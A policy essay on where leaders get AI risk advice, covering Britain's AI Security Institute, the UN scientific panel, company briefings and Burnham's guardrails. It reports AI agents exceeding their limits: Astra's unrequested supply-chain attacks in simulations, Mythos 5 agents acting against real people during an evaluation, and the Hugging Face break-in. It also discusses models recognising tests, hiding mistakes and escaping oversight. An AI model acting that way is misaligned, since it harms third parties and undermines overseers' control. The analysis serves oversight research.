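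AISI has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to large public computers. Its American counterpart will receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But even AISI is small compared with the companies it tests. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of training one frontier model at about $500 million, more than five times AISI's annual budget.

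Still, AISI can be fast. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held it back from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Other governments outside the United States had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI chose to tell them.

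### What a minister could learn from one test

AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows both the value and the limits of this work. The evaluation covered supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install instead of breaking into each victim's computer. AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

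The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 6.3 per cent.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra had left alone the forbidden targets that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked. The two results are compatible because the tasks and temptations were different. But a minister who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was much better behaved than the old one. Given both sets of results, the safer conclusion is that Astra's behaviour depends heavily on the situation, and that nobody yet knows in which situations it behaves worst.

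AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. The minister can use the percentages to compare two models under the same conditions, but the three-in-ten figure does not predict how often Astra will attack real software.

AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Officials may have known earlier, but customers and other governments did not.

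Some of AISI's work also gives ministers a rough idea of how soon open models may match today's leading closed ones. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If this pattern holds and a company restricts a model today because it is too good at hacking, anyone may be able to download a similar one in about half a year, so hospitals and power companies would have roughly that long to fix their systems.

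Testing is itself risky. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, and it has since changed the security of its test systems. AISI deserves some credit for publishing this, but the government's specialists had made much the same mistake as the companies. This suggests containing these agents is hard even for people who expect trouble.

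### New names and mandates

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Observers took this to mean that it would set aside issues such as biased algorithms and free speech. Its work extends beyond national security, though, and in 2026 has included studies of whether chatbots flatter their users, whether they disclose that they are AI when asked, and how much they help with office work.

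The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. CAISI would still test models for security threats, but it would also protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. It may therefore find it awkward to publish a result that foreign regulators would use against an American company. In October 2026 the administration renamed it again, putting "Super Intelligence" in the title.

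The US government can learn more about a model before its release than CAISI's small budget suggests. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models over their cyber abilities. Companies find it hard to refuse such requests from their home government, which gives the US more leverage than Britain, although Britain has more testers.

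### What the network of institutes produces

The institutes' international network grew out of the Seoul summit. In December 2025 it too dropped the word "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

Its members mostly produce testing methods. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise in testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber threats. In 2026 they set out what they agreed was good testing practice and which questions remained open, and met in Seoul in July to continue that work. A shared threshold like the one in the September call would depend on such common methods.

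The network does not issue a shared assessment of each new model, though that is probably what a prime minister without a large institute would want most. Smaller groups sometimes come closer to providing one. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. China has a similar institute but was not among the governments that agreed to form the network.

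### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The members were chosen for their expertise and serve three-year terms. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

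The panel's job is to summarise existing research in short briefs on urgent subjects and in a longer yearly report, which it presents at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can't recommend policies. The General Assembly also barred it from covering military AI, so it can't advise on human control of military decisions, which the American and Chinese presidents reportedly discussed in Shenzhen. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the work with money or help in kind.

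The members wrote their first report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. They published it on 1 July 2026, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). António Guterres told governments at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know", as quoted in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the UN panel's members could not tell whether AI would raise productivity across whole economies, how it would affect employment, or how much it had increased the danger of a deliberate pandemic. They also had little evidence on whether any existing AI rules worked. They described the report as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in every detail, but it does not show who disagreed about what.

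Its most useful finding for leaders is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that even government experts who have it mainly see the test data developers choose to share. For a country with no institute, the panel may be the only source of technical advice that neither a company nor another government controls.

In September, about ten weeks after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the incident and on AI agents. The panel defined loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Bengio's other report defines it more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The break-in does not meet that definition,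 because people stopped the agents, but it comes much closer to meeting the panel's, because they may not be able to do so reliably. A minister who asks whether AI has already escaped human control could therefore get a different answer depending on which document the adviser had read.

### The companies as advisers

Executives brief leaders both in public, as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did at the UN Security Council, and in private calls and meetings. Andy Burnham drew on a letter from AISI and conversations with lab heads before he proposed his four guardrails.

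Governments would be less informed if they refused to listen to AI companies. A chief executive can tell a prime minister what a model did in training last week, which no outside scientist would know. The companies also know their own plans, including how much of their research they intend to hand over to AI.

When an executive briefs a leader by phone, scientists cannot review the claims, rivals cannot dispute them, and the leader may not know what to ask. Executives can also have reasons to distort the truth. They might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress investors, play down its faults to avoid a delay, or stress the dangers to win rules that suit them. Even an honest executive will probably describe the tests the company chose to run, and the Astra results show how much that choice can matter.

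Competitors could provide one check. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Each has the skill and the incentive to find the other's mistakes, but also an incentive to exaggerate them.

A simpler remedy is for leaders to check what executives tell them. After a call, an official could ask the company for the claim in writing and the test results behind it, then have AISI or another institute repeat the most important test.

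| Source | Speed | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with some shorter updates | None of its own | Writers control the text; governments and companies comment | Forecasts, scenarios and lists of missing evidence |
| AISI | Days to weeks for a single model | Yes, if the developer agrees | State body that needs the developers' cooperation | Results under stated conditions; little on real-world likelihood |
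| UN panel | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects | None of its own | Members take no instructions from governments | Broad consensus and a list of gaps; dissent not visible |
| Companies | Immediate | Complete | Lowest, since they are selling the models | Varies; private claims are hard to check |

These sources overlap more than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on AISI's advisory board. AISI supplied nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat, and two of the report's senior advisers also belong to the UN panel. When all three bodies give the same warning, a leader should not count it as three independent opinions. The overlap has practical benefits, such as less duplicated work, but governments would learn more if some reviewers started out as sceptics.

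### Is official science a year behind?

The charge that the advice is out of date is roughly right for anyone who reads the latest International AI Safety Report at the end of 2026. The report only covers evidence from before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at publication and is now about a year old.

The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to one study cited by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If so, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of three to eight. An official who still believes that AI agents can reliably do only half-hour programming jobs greatly underestimates the systems companies now sell.

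Forecasts can go out of date even faster. Experts quoted in the February report gave an even chance that models would score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by 2030. By July, the UN panel put the best score at 88 per cent.

The writers acknowledge this weakness, describing reviews like theirs as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Many of their conclusions, such as the warning that models can often recognise a test, last longer than the scores. A leader can use a yearly report to understand problems like this and turn to a safety institute for the latest measurements.

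A faster report would also give reviewers less time to catch errors, and early claims about AI often turn out to be wrong. The UN panel's brief on Hugging Face is a reasonable compromise, because it covered one event within weeks and left the wider assessment for later. AISI's findings on Mythos came even faster, but they covered only one kind of ability in one model.

### Does it give too much weight to speculative risks?

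Other critics make the opposite complaint, that official science focuses too much on dangers that may never arrive. They can point out that Bengio signed both of the main public warnings of 2023, and that his team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier. That edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous one had covered.

The contents do not support the strongest version of this complaint. Loss of control takes up about eight of the 52 pages on risk. The rest cover subjects such as fraud, cyberattacks, unreliable systems and jobs, where much of the harm is already happening or easy to measure. The writers also included evidence that makes AI look less impressive, such as a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex tasks.

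The UN panel covers more of the everyday harms than Bengio's report does. In one of its examples, a machine translation system turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a Tigrinya message about intravenous insecticides. Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. That finding is more useful to a health minister in the region than a forecast about superintelligence, and a leader who read only Bengio's report would miss it.

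A better version of the complaint is that the scientists rarely say how likely the worst outcomes are. The UN panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but that gives a finance minister no probability to weigh against the cost of a new hospital. When the panel's report came out, Bengio similarly said that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is true, but science cannot guarantee the safety of most things, so the statement does little to help a government decide how much to spend.

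The scientists have a fair reason for not giving such a probability, because nobody has the data to calculate it and a made-up number could do more harm than admitting "we don't know". But they also lacked firm data on the future speed of AI research, and they still reported what different experts expected and which assumptions changed their minds. They could do the same for harm. For example, they could ask specialists how likely an AI-assisted attack is to black out a major city within two years, then publish the full range of answers and the evidence that would change them.

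## Do officials understand the technical stakes?

Some officials can now describe the dangers of advanced AI accurately, including how uncertain they are, but their proposals usually cover only some of those dangers. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham read MPs a careful account of recursive self-improvement, then proposed guardrails that don't address its main difficulty, speed. Surveys and briefings suggest that many legislators know little about AI. There is very little evidence on heads of government as a group, and a leader who does nothing may still have understood the warnings about AI.

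### Three tests of understanding

A prime minister needs to know enough about AI to choose between policies, but doesn't need to know how to train a model. An official passes the naming test by mentioning the risk at all, and the explanation test by correctly describing how the harm could happen and how sure anyone can be that it will. The official passes the remedy test if their proposals would act on the cause of that harm.

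Naming a catastrophic risk proves little about whether an official understands it, because a speechwriter can add the sentence in a minute. The governments at Bletchley Park all named catastrophic harm, and many of them later endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". It is unlikely that they had forgotten what they knew. A minister could also warn that AI might escape human control and then propose a ban on humanoid robots, which would suggest that the minister thinks the danger comes from their physical form.

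The explanation test is harder to fake, especially if the official has to answer follow-up questions without notes. The remedy test matters most to the public, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because an official who fails it may not know which measures would work, or may know and not want to pay for them.

Officials can understand the technical stakes without being alarmed. An official who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can show that understanding by explaining what would have to happen first, describing how confident the experts are, and choosing cheap precautions that fit this assessment.

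### What AISI told the prime minister

The day before Burnham's hearing, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute briefed him in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP whose question prompted Burnham to read from the letter, posted a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). According to Byrne, the directors wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI "without any human involvement", which they called recursive self-improvement.

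The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of the hearing, makes the same distinction more sharply. The primer calls the growing delegation of research work to AI systems "AI R&D automation", and notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means only the full automation of the process. AI R&D automation is happening now. Agents write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

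Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised the figures in the letter. In August 2026, Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed agents that each day did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

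These figures do not mean that OpenAI's research has become many times faster. Agents may spend much of their time on experiments that a researcher would not have bothered to run, or on code that somebody later throws away.

According to the same summary, the directors thought even partial automation was dangerous. If AI systems produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. One of those systems might miss a fault that makes a model slightly more likely to hide its mistakes. If that model then helps train its successor, the fault may carry over, and the successor will be better at hiding it.

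Outsiders might find out late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico's account of the letter, reported that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

The directors wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations". They saw "no reliable evidence" that these methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

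They concluded that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They listed things that might slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that much of their data came from the developers' own assessments.

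### What Burnham kept and what his office changed

Burnham did well in the committee room. He read out the passage on recursive self-improvement and the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain" in both. He told MPs that he did not want to leave the wrong impression and that AI could be "a major force for good". His office published the letter that afternoon, so anyone could compare it with his account.

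The Prime Minister's Office was less careful in its press release, which quoted him as warning of systems that could build themselves "without human control" and left out the words "highly uncertain".

| | AISI's directors | Burnham to MPs | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People's role** | AI might build better AI "without any human involvement" | Read out unchanged | AI that could build itself "without human control" |
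| **Uncertainty** | "Highly uncertain" about how far automation goes and about the conclusion | Kept both times | "Could", with no mention of high uncertainty |
| **Main danger** | Abilities may outpace oversight | The same, plus a "tipping point" into significant harm | A "dangerous tipping point" |
| **Safety methods** | "Significant limitations" | Not in the two passages LBC quoted him reading | No guarantee that people could control the result |

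Being involved in a process is different from controlling it. When a plane flies on autopilot, the pilot may do nothing for hours but is still in control because they can take over. In a lab, staff might approve every step of an AI system's research yet have little control over it because they can't follow the work. A government that confuses involvement with control could require a person to sign off on each new model, then find that nobody understood what that person was signing.

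Elsewhere in the same press release, Downing Street described the tipping point better, as the stage when AI improves itself in ways people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. But in the hearing, Burnham used "tipping point" for the moment when AI could turn into "a technology that creates significant harm", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The phrase also suggests a sudden change, while AISI's primer describes a more gradual one, in which each generation of AI has more influence on the next as AI systems do more of the work.

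Downing Street also claimed that the models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is wrong, because Dario Amodei, for one, had predicted in February 2025 that AI might be comparable to a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027. The mistake matters because it suggests that no government could have prepared.

The message changed again as it spread. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* went further than either the directors or Burnham, since a system that operates without human control has already escaped it. An extra word also changed the meaning of LBC's quotation. In Byrne's transcript, there is evidence that using AI "is accelerating development", meaning that the use of AI is speeding up its progress. LBC's version, "an accelerating development", means only that companies are using AI more and more.

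Burnham's example of the danger was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him telling MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that nobody had established who was responsible. If criminals or a foreign state used AI to break in, that was misuse, and it is not evidence about whether AI can build its own successor. The two subjects are indirectly connected, because faster AI research would produce stronger hacking tools sooner. But a voter who heard them discussed together could easily conclude that a self-improving machine had attacked the benefits system.

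Burnham clearly passes the naming test. What he told MPs also passes the explanation test, though his office's version is weaker.

### Do his guardrails answer the letter?

Burnham's guardrails on openness and outside checks could address two problems the directors described: developers choose how much risk to accept, and they use powerful models internally before outsiders know about them. Governments could learn about a dangerous model months earlier if the guardrails cover that internal use, but guardrails limited to released products would miss much of what worried AISI.

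Burnham's guardrail on human control restates the aim, and he has not explained what a lab should do if it cannot show that its safety methods are adequate. His fourth guardrail, keeping AI a force for good, has little to do with automated research.

The biggest omission is speed. If AI abilities might grow faster than oversight, a government can try to slow the abilities, speed up oversight, or both. Burnham has done some work to speed up oversight. The latest Budget included £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. Only part of that money will go to understanding frontier models, and none of it will help if a lab's research doubles in speed before AISI has hired the people to examine that research.

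In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues described a way to directly influence the pace of automated research. Governments would specify in advance when such research was likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, governments would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that made further automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues weren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and worried that governments might regulate badly. They wanted preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless, such as giving the government and the public more information about it.

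AISI next plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research and managing risk, which fit the letter better than the guardrails do. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that labs were unlikely to be transparent by choice and suggested that Britain consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would give the standards some force, although a lab could still do its most sensitive research abroad.

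Burnham therefore only partly passes the remedy test, but he has learned quickly. At Prime Minister's Questions in September, he was asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. He answered in general terms that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In November he admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and he credited that minister, Kanishka Narayan, with raising everyone's understanding far above its level a few months earlier.

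### Von der Leyen's date and Trump's new word

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI was now expected to approach human reasoning in 2026, instead of around 2050. When asked for the documents behind this claim, the Commission pointed to, among other material, public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Dozens of scientists then asked her in an open letter to withdraw the claim, arguing that she had repeated tech companies' marketing.

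Von der Leyen was talking about an ability more than a risk, so the naming test hardly applies. She fails the explanation test because she gave a single date with no range and did not define "human reasoning". This made her claim too vague to check. Her supporters could point to AI's high scores on very hard mathematics problems by July 2026, but her critics could reply that reasoning includes much more than mathematics.

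The scientists were right to complain about the source of the forecasts. Executives can be correct about their own technology, as the previous section's comparison of advisers suggests. But a president who plans a seven-year budget around their forecasts should at least tell the public where the forecasts came from and ask someone independent whether they are plausible.

Donald Trump, by contrast, uses "super intelligence" as his name for all AI. A future agreement restricting "super intelligence" would cover a chatbot that helps with homework under the American usage, but might cover nothing that exists under the researchers' usage. Trump has mentioned the danger of extinction mostly to mock it, so he passes only the naming test.

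None of this proves that Trump's government is ignorant, since a president can misuse a word that his staff use well. The name was a branding decision, and officials under him test models for dangerous abilities.

### What surveys and briefings show

Most of the systematic evidence is about people far less powerful than a president. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Many of the officials felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, as well as benefits such as innovation. Most supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys.

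The officials in this survey rated their own knowledge, which people often do badly, so a confident official may know less than a worried one. The officials also run towns and counties, and few of them would ever have to decide whether a lab may release a model. Their answers are now three years old. The survey is still useful because it suggests that support for regulation can grow without much understanding of the technology.

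An experiment by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff suggests why. They emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and tracked who followed the links. Stories about AI attracted roughly as much interest as expert information. A click is a very weak measure of understanding, but the result fits Burnham's choice of example, because a cyberattack that stopped people from using government services last Friday will hold a politician's attention better than a graph of research speed.

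ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, has published the closest thing to a survey of British legislators' understanding of AI. Leticia García Martínez of the group briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimated that at least four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that many had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Lack of time seemed to be the main problem.

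ControlAI has an obvious interest in concluding that lawmakers need briefing. García Martínez judged their knowledge from conversation rather than a test, and the people who accepted her invitation may have differed from those who ignored it. The rest of Parliament may know even less if the curious were more likely to accept, or more if those who already understood AI saw no need for a meeting. Her account is good evidence that many legislators lack time and basic knowledge, but her percentages are rough.

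Even keen legislators can struggle to get expert help. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI on 7 September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested in July. In mid-November the committee, which Byrne chairs, published a report on AI safety, and he said that Burnham had picked up many of its principles. If so, Parliament was ahead of the prime minister on at least some of the policy.

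Debates are another possible source of evidence. The exchanges reveal more than a count of words such as "extinction" or "loss of control", which shows only whether speakers named a risk. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a member reminded a minister that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of future AI systems that might evade human oversight. The member also quoted AISI's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", according to Westminster Brief. The government's position was that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by AISI's findings. That answer did not fit the warning, because an existing regulator for medicines or banking can't do much about research inside an AI lab.

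No comparable survey of heads of government appears to exist, and one would be hard to conduct because there are fewer than 200 such leaders, they rarely answer researchers' questions, and other people write most of what they say in public. A good speech may show only that the leader has a good adviser. Having a good adviser is often enough, but in a crisis a leader might have to judge within an hour whether an AI incident is an accident, and the best adviser may be unreachable.

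The UN's scientific panel found expertise scarce in most countries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described many governments as lacking the technical understanding to police AI and dependent on companies to regulate themselves. These findings make it likely that many leaders get poor advice, but they are about whole governments and don't show what any one leader knows.

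### Are leaders ignorant or unwilling?

Better advice is the solution if leaders fail to act because they don't understand the technical stakes, but it will change very little if they understand them and have reasons not to act.

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, is a good example of the second explanation. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that AI would help end a decade of slow growth. He also said that AISI was studying the loss of human control, among other subjects. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government did not yet know their full extent.

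That describes both the risk and the uncertainty accurately. Kyle was also responsible for the promised law on the most powerful AI models, but he never introduced it. Ignorance doesn't explain this well. A Labour contributor who wants a ban on superintelligence blamed "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). When Burnham took office in July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected him to have trouble balancing domestic priorities against a harsher international climate.

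Governments have clear incentives to avoid strict AI rules. A strict rule could drive away investment this year, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never come, and voters are unlikely to credit a government for a disaster that did not happen. Each country also fears that its rivals will carry on. Experts can also be drawn to better-paid work. In a published letter to the government, a UK parliamentary committee raised concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and the chair of a public research agency, had been appointed to a global lobbying role.

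A more generous reading is that leaders understand the warnings but disagree about what to do. Rishi Sunak argued in October 2023 that Britain should not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand, and he set up an institute to study it instead. Even if that was the wrong decision, it does not show that he misunderstood the warnings.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

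- **Briefing papers.** If a leader received a clear account of the danger and rejected the matching measure on grounds of cost, ignorance was not the reason. Governments usually keep such papers secret for decades, but a parliamentary committee could ask for them sooner.
- **Cheap and expensive measures.** A leader held back by incentives should adopt the cheap ones and avoid the costly ones. A leader who doesn't understand should choose more or less at random.
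- **Changes in one thing at a time.** If a leader's policy changes after an election but before any new briefing, politics is the likelier cause.
- **Randomised briefings.** Researchers could brief half of a group of willing legislators and compare how the two halves later question ministers and vote.

The available evidence favours incentives as the explanation, at least for Britain and the United States. The proposals leaders have made since the summer's incidents all include fairly undemanding measures, such as incident reporting, but none includes a duty to slow down. Trump's tone softened after his party lost the midterm elections, and there is no sign that he had learned anything new about AI. Burnham's change of mind is harder to interpret, because AISI's letter to him, a major cyberattack and a growth in public interest in AI that he called "unbelievable" all came within a short time.

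Ignorance probably explains more among ordinary legislators and in countries without their own institute. The two causes also reinforce each other. A leader who has already decided not to regulate has little reason to learn why regulation might be necessary.

A committee could learn a lot in ten minutes by asking a prime minister questions that have no prepared answer. What would human control mean in a lab where AI systems check most of the code? What result from AISI would lead you to delay a release? A leader who understood the problem but did not want to act would probably answer the first question clearly and avoid the second.

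### Are the alarmed officials the ones who are misinformed?

Some experts think the officials who sound most worried understand the technology least. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and led AI research at Meta for many years. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and a real ability to plan, and that making them larger will not change this. He has compared trying to make superhuman AI safe today to trying to make jet engines safe in 1930, before anyone had built one.

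If LeCun is right, a prime minister who warns about self-improving AI is preparing for the wrong kind of AI and may burden useful research. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident dates like von der Leyen's, but it is a weaker answer to AISI. Agents built on the kind of model he considers a dead end still broke into Hugging Face. AISI's directors also argued that people might not be able to check the work fast enough, which could happen with AI that is fast, useful and often wrong. They did not claim that language models would reach human-level intelligence.

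Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* offers a narrower criticism. Its author works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. He agreed that letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical oversight would be a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. But he thought most talk of recursive self-improvement had become "dramatically oversimplified", because it treats any use of AI in AI research as a step towards disaster. He argued that people have long used technologies to help produce more of the same technology, which he called weak recursion. Toolmakers used iron tools, for example, without anyone losing control of iron.

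He has a professional interest in this argument, since OpenAI would benefit from gentler rules on automated research. But the distinction is sound, and close to the one in AISI's primer. Downing Street's phrase "systems that could build themselves without human control" is weaker because it makes the extreme case sound like the only one.

The facts are also in dispute. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also speaking for themselves, objected that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If the extra computing power explains most of the improvement, AI's contribution to the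 research may still be modest.

An official could ask for a better measurement, since choosing the more famous scientist can't settle the disagreement. A lab could give two similar research teams the same number of chips and the same problems, but let only one team use its latest AI agents. After a month, AISI could compare the teams' progress.

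## What can the summits do that the UN, the G7 and the G20 cannot?

An AI summit can bring the American and Chinese governments together with the companies that build frontier AI for two days to discuss only that technology. The G7 does not include China. The G20 includes both countries, but its leaders have the whole world economy to discuss. The UN includes nearly every country, which gives its decisions more legitimacy but usually makes them slower.

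But a summit cannot make law or inspect a lab, and the series has no permanent staff to check whether anyone kept their promises. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi also made little use of the series' main advantage, because they gave frontier AI so little time.

### How the forums differ

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Staff | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites, including companies | Each government chooses whether to endorse the host's text | The host's officials | None |
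| G7 | Seven rich democracies, plus the EU | Consensus | The host's officials, with help from the OECD | None |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | The host's officials, with help from the previous and next hosts | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, including some outside Europe | Each state chooses whether to ratify | The Council of Europe's secretariat | Binds states that ratify, once it is in force |
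| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members; companies and campaigners take part | Discussion only | UN officials and two ambassadors as co-chairs | None |

**The Council of Europe** is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's members. The United States signed it under Joe Biden but would have to ratify it to be bound. China took no part in the negotiations.

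Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban particular uses. But the convention is poorly suited to addressing extreme risks, because it exempts national security activities and gives each government a lot of freedom over how to treat private companies, which build nearly all the leading models.

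**The G7** can move quickly because it has few members and most of them are allies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers two days before the Bletchley summit. Companies can now answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of their texts from the June summit in Évian, France, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders' most detailed commitments on AI were about protecting children, for example from AI-generated abuse images. They also discussed supply chains, data centres and the sharing of incident reports, and had lunch with executives from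 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

That lunch weakened one of the AI summits' claims to be distinctive. Before the Paris summit, Velasco argued in *The AI Summit Series* that the series needed to stand out by inviting companies and civil society, concentrating on advanced AI and working closely with the safety institutes. The G7 now invites the companies too, and the last two summits did little to set themselves apart in the other two ways.

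**The G20** has the right members for a deal on frontier AI, but each host sets the priorities for its year. Britain wants to shift the focus from deregulation at the Miami summit to AI safety at the Manchester summit, but the next host could drop Britain's compact from the agenda just as quickly. South Korea, which is due to chair the G20 in 2028, may be more willing than most to continue the work because it co-hosted the Seoul AI summit.

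### The UN Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. It carried out a promise from the Global Digital Compact, a broad technology agreement that governments adopted in 2024. The resolution created the UN's scientific panel, which gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss that evidence and compare their policies. It does not oblige any government to regulate AI.

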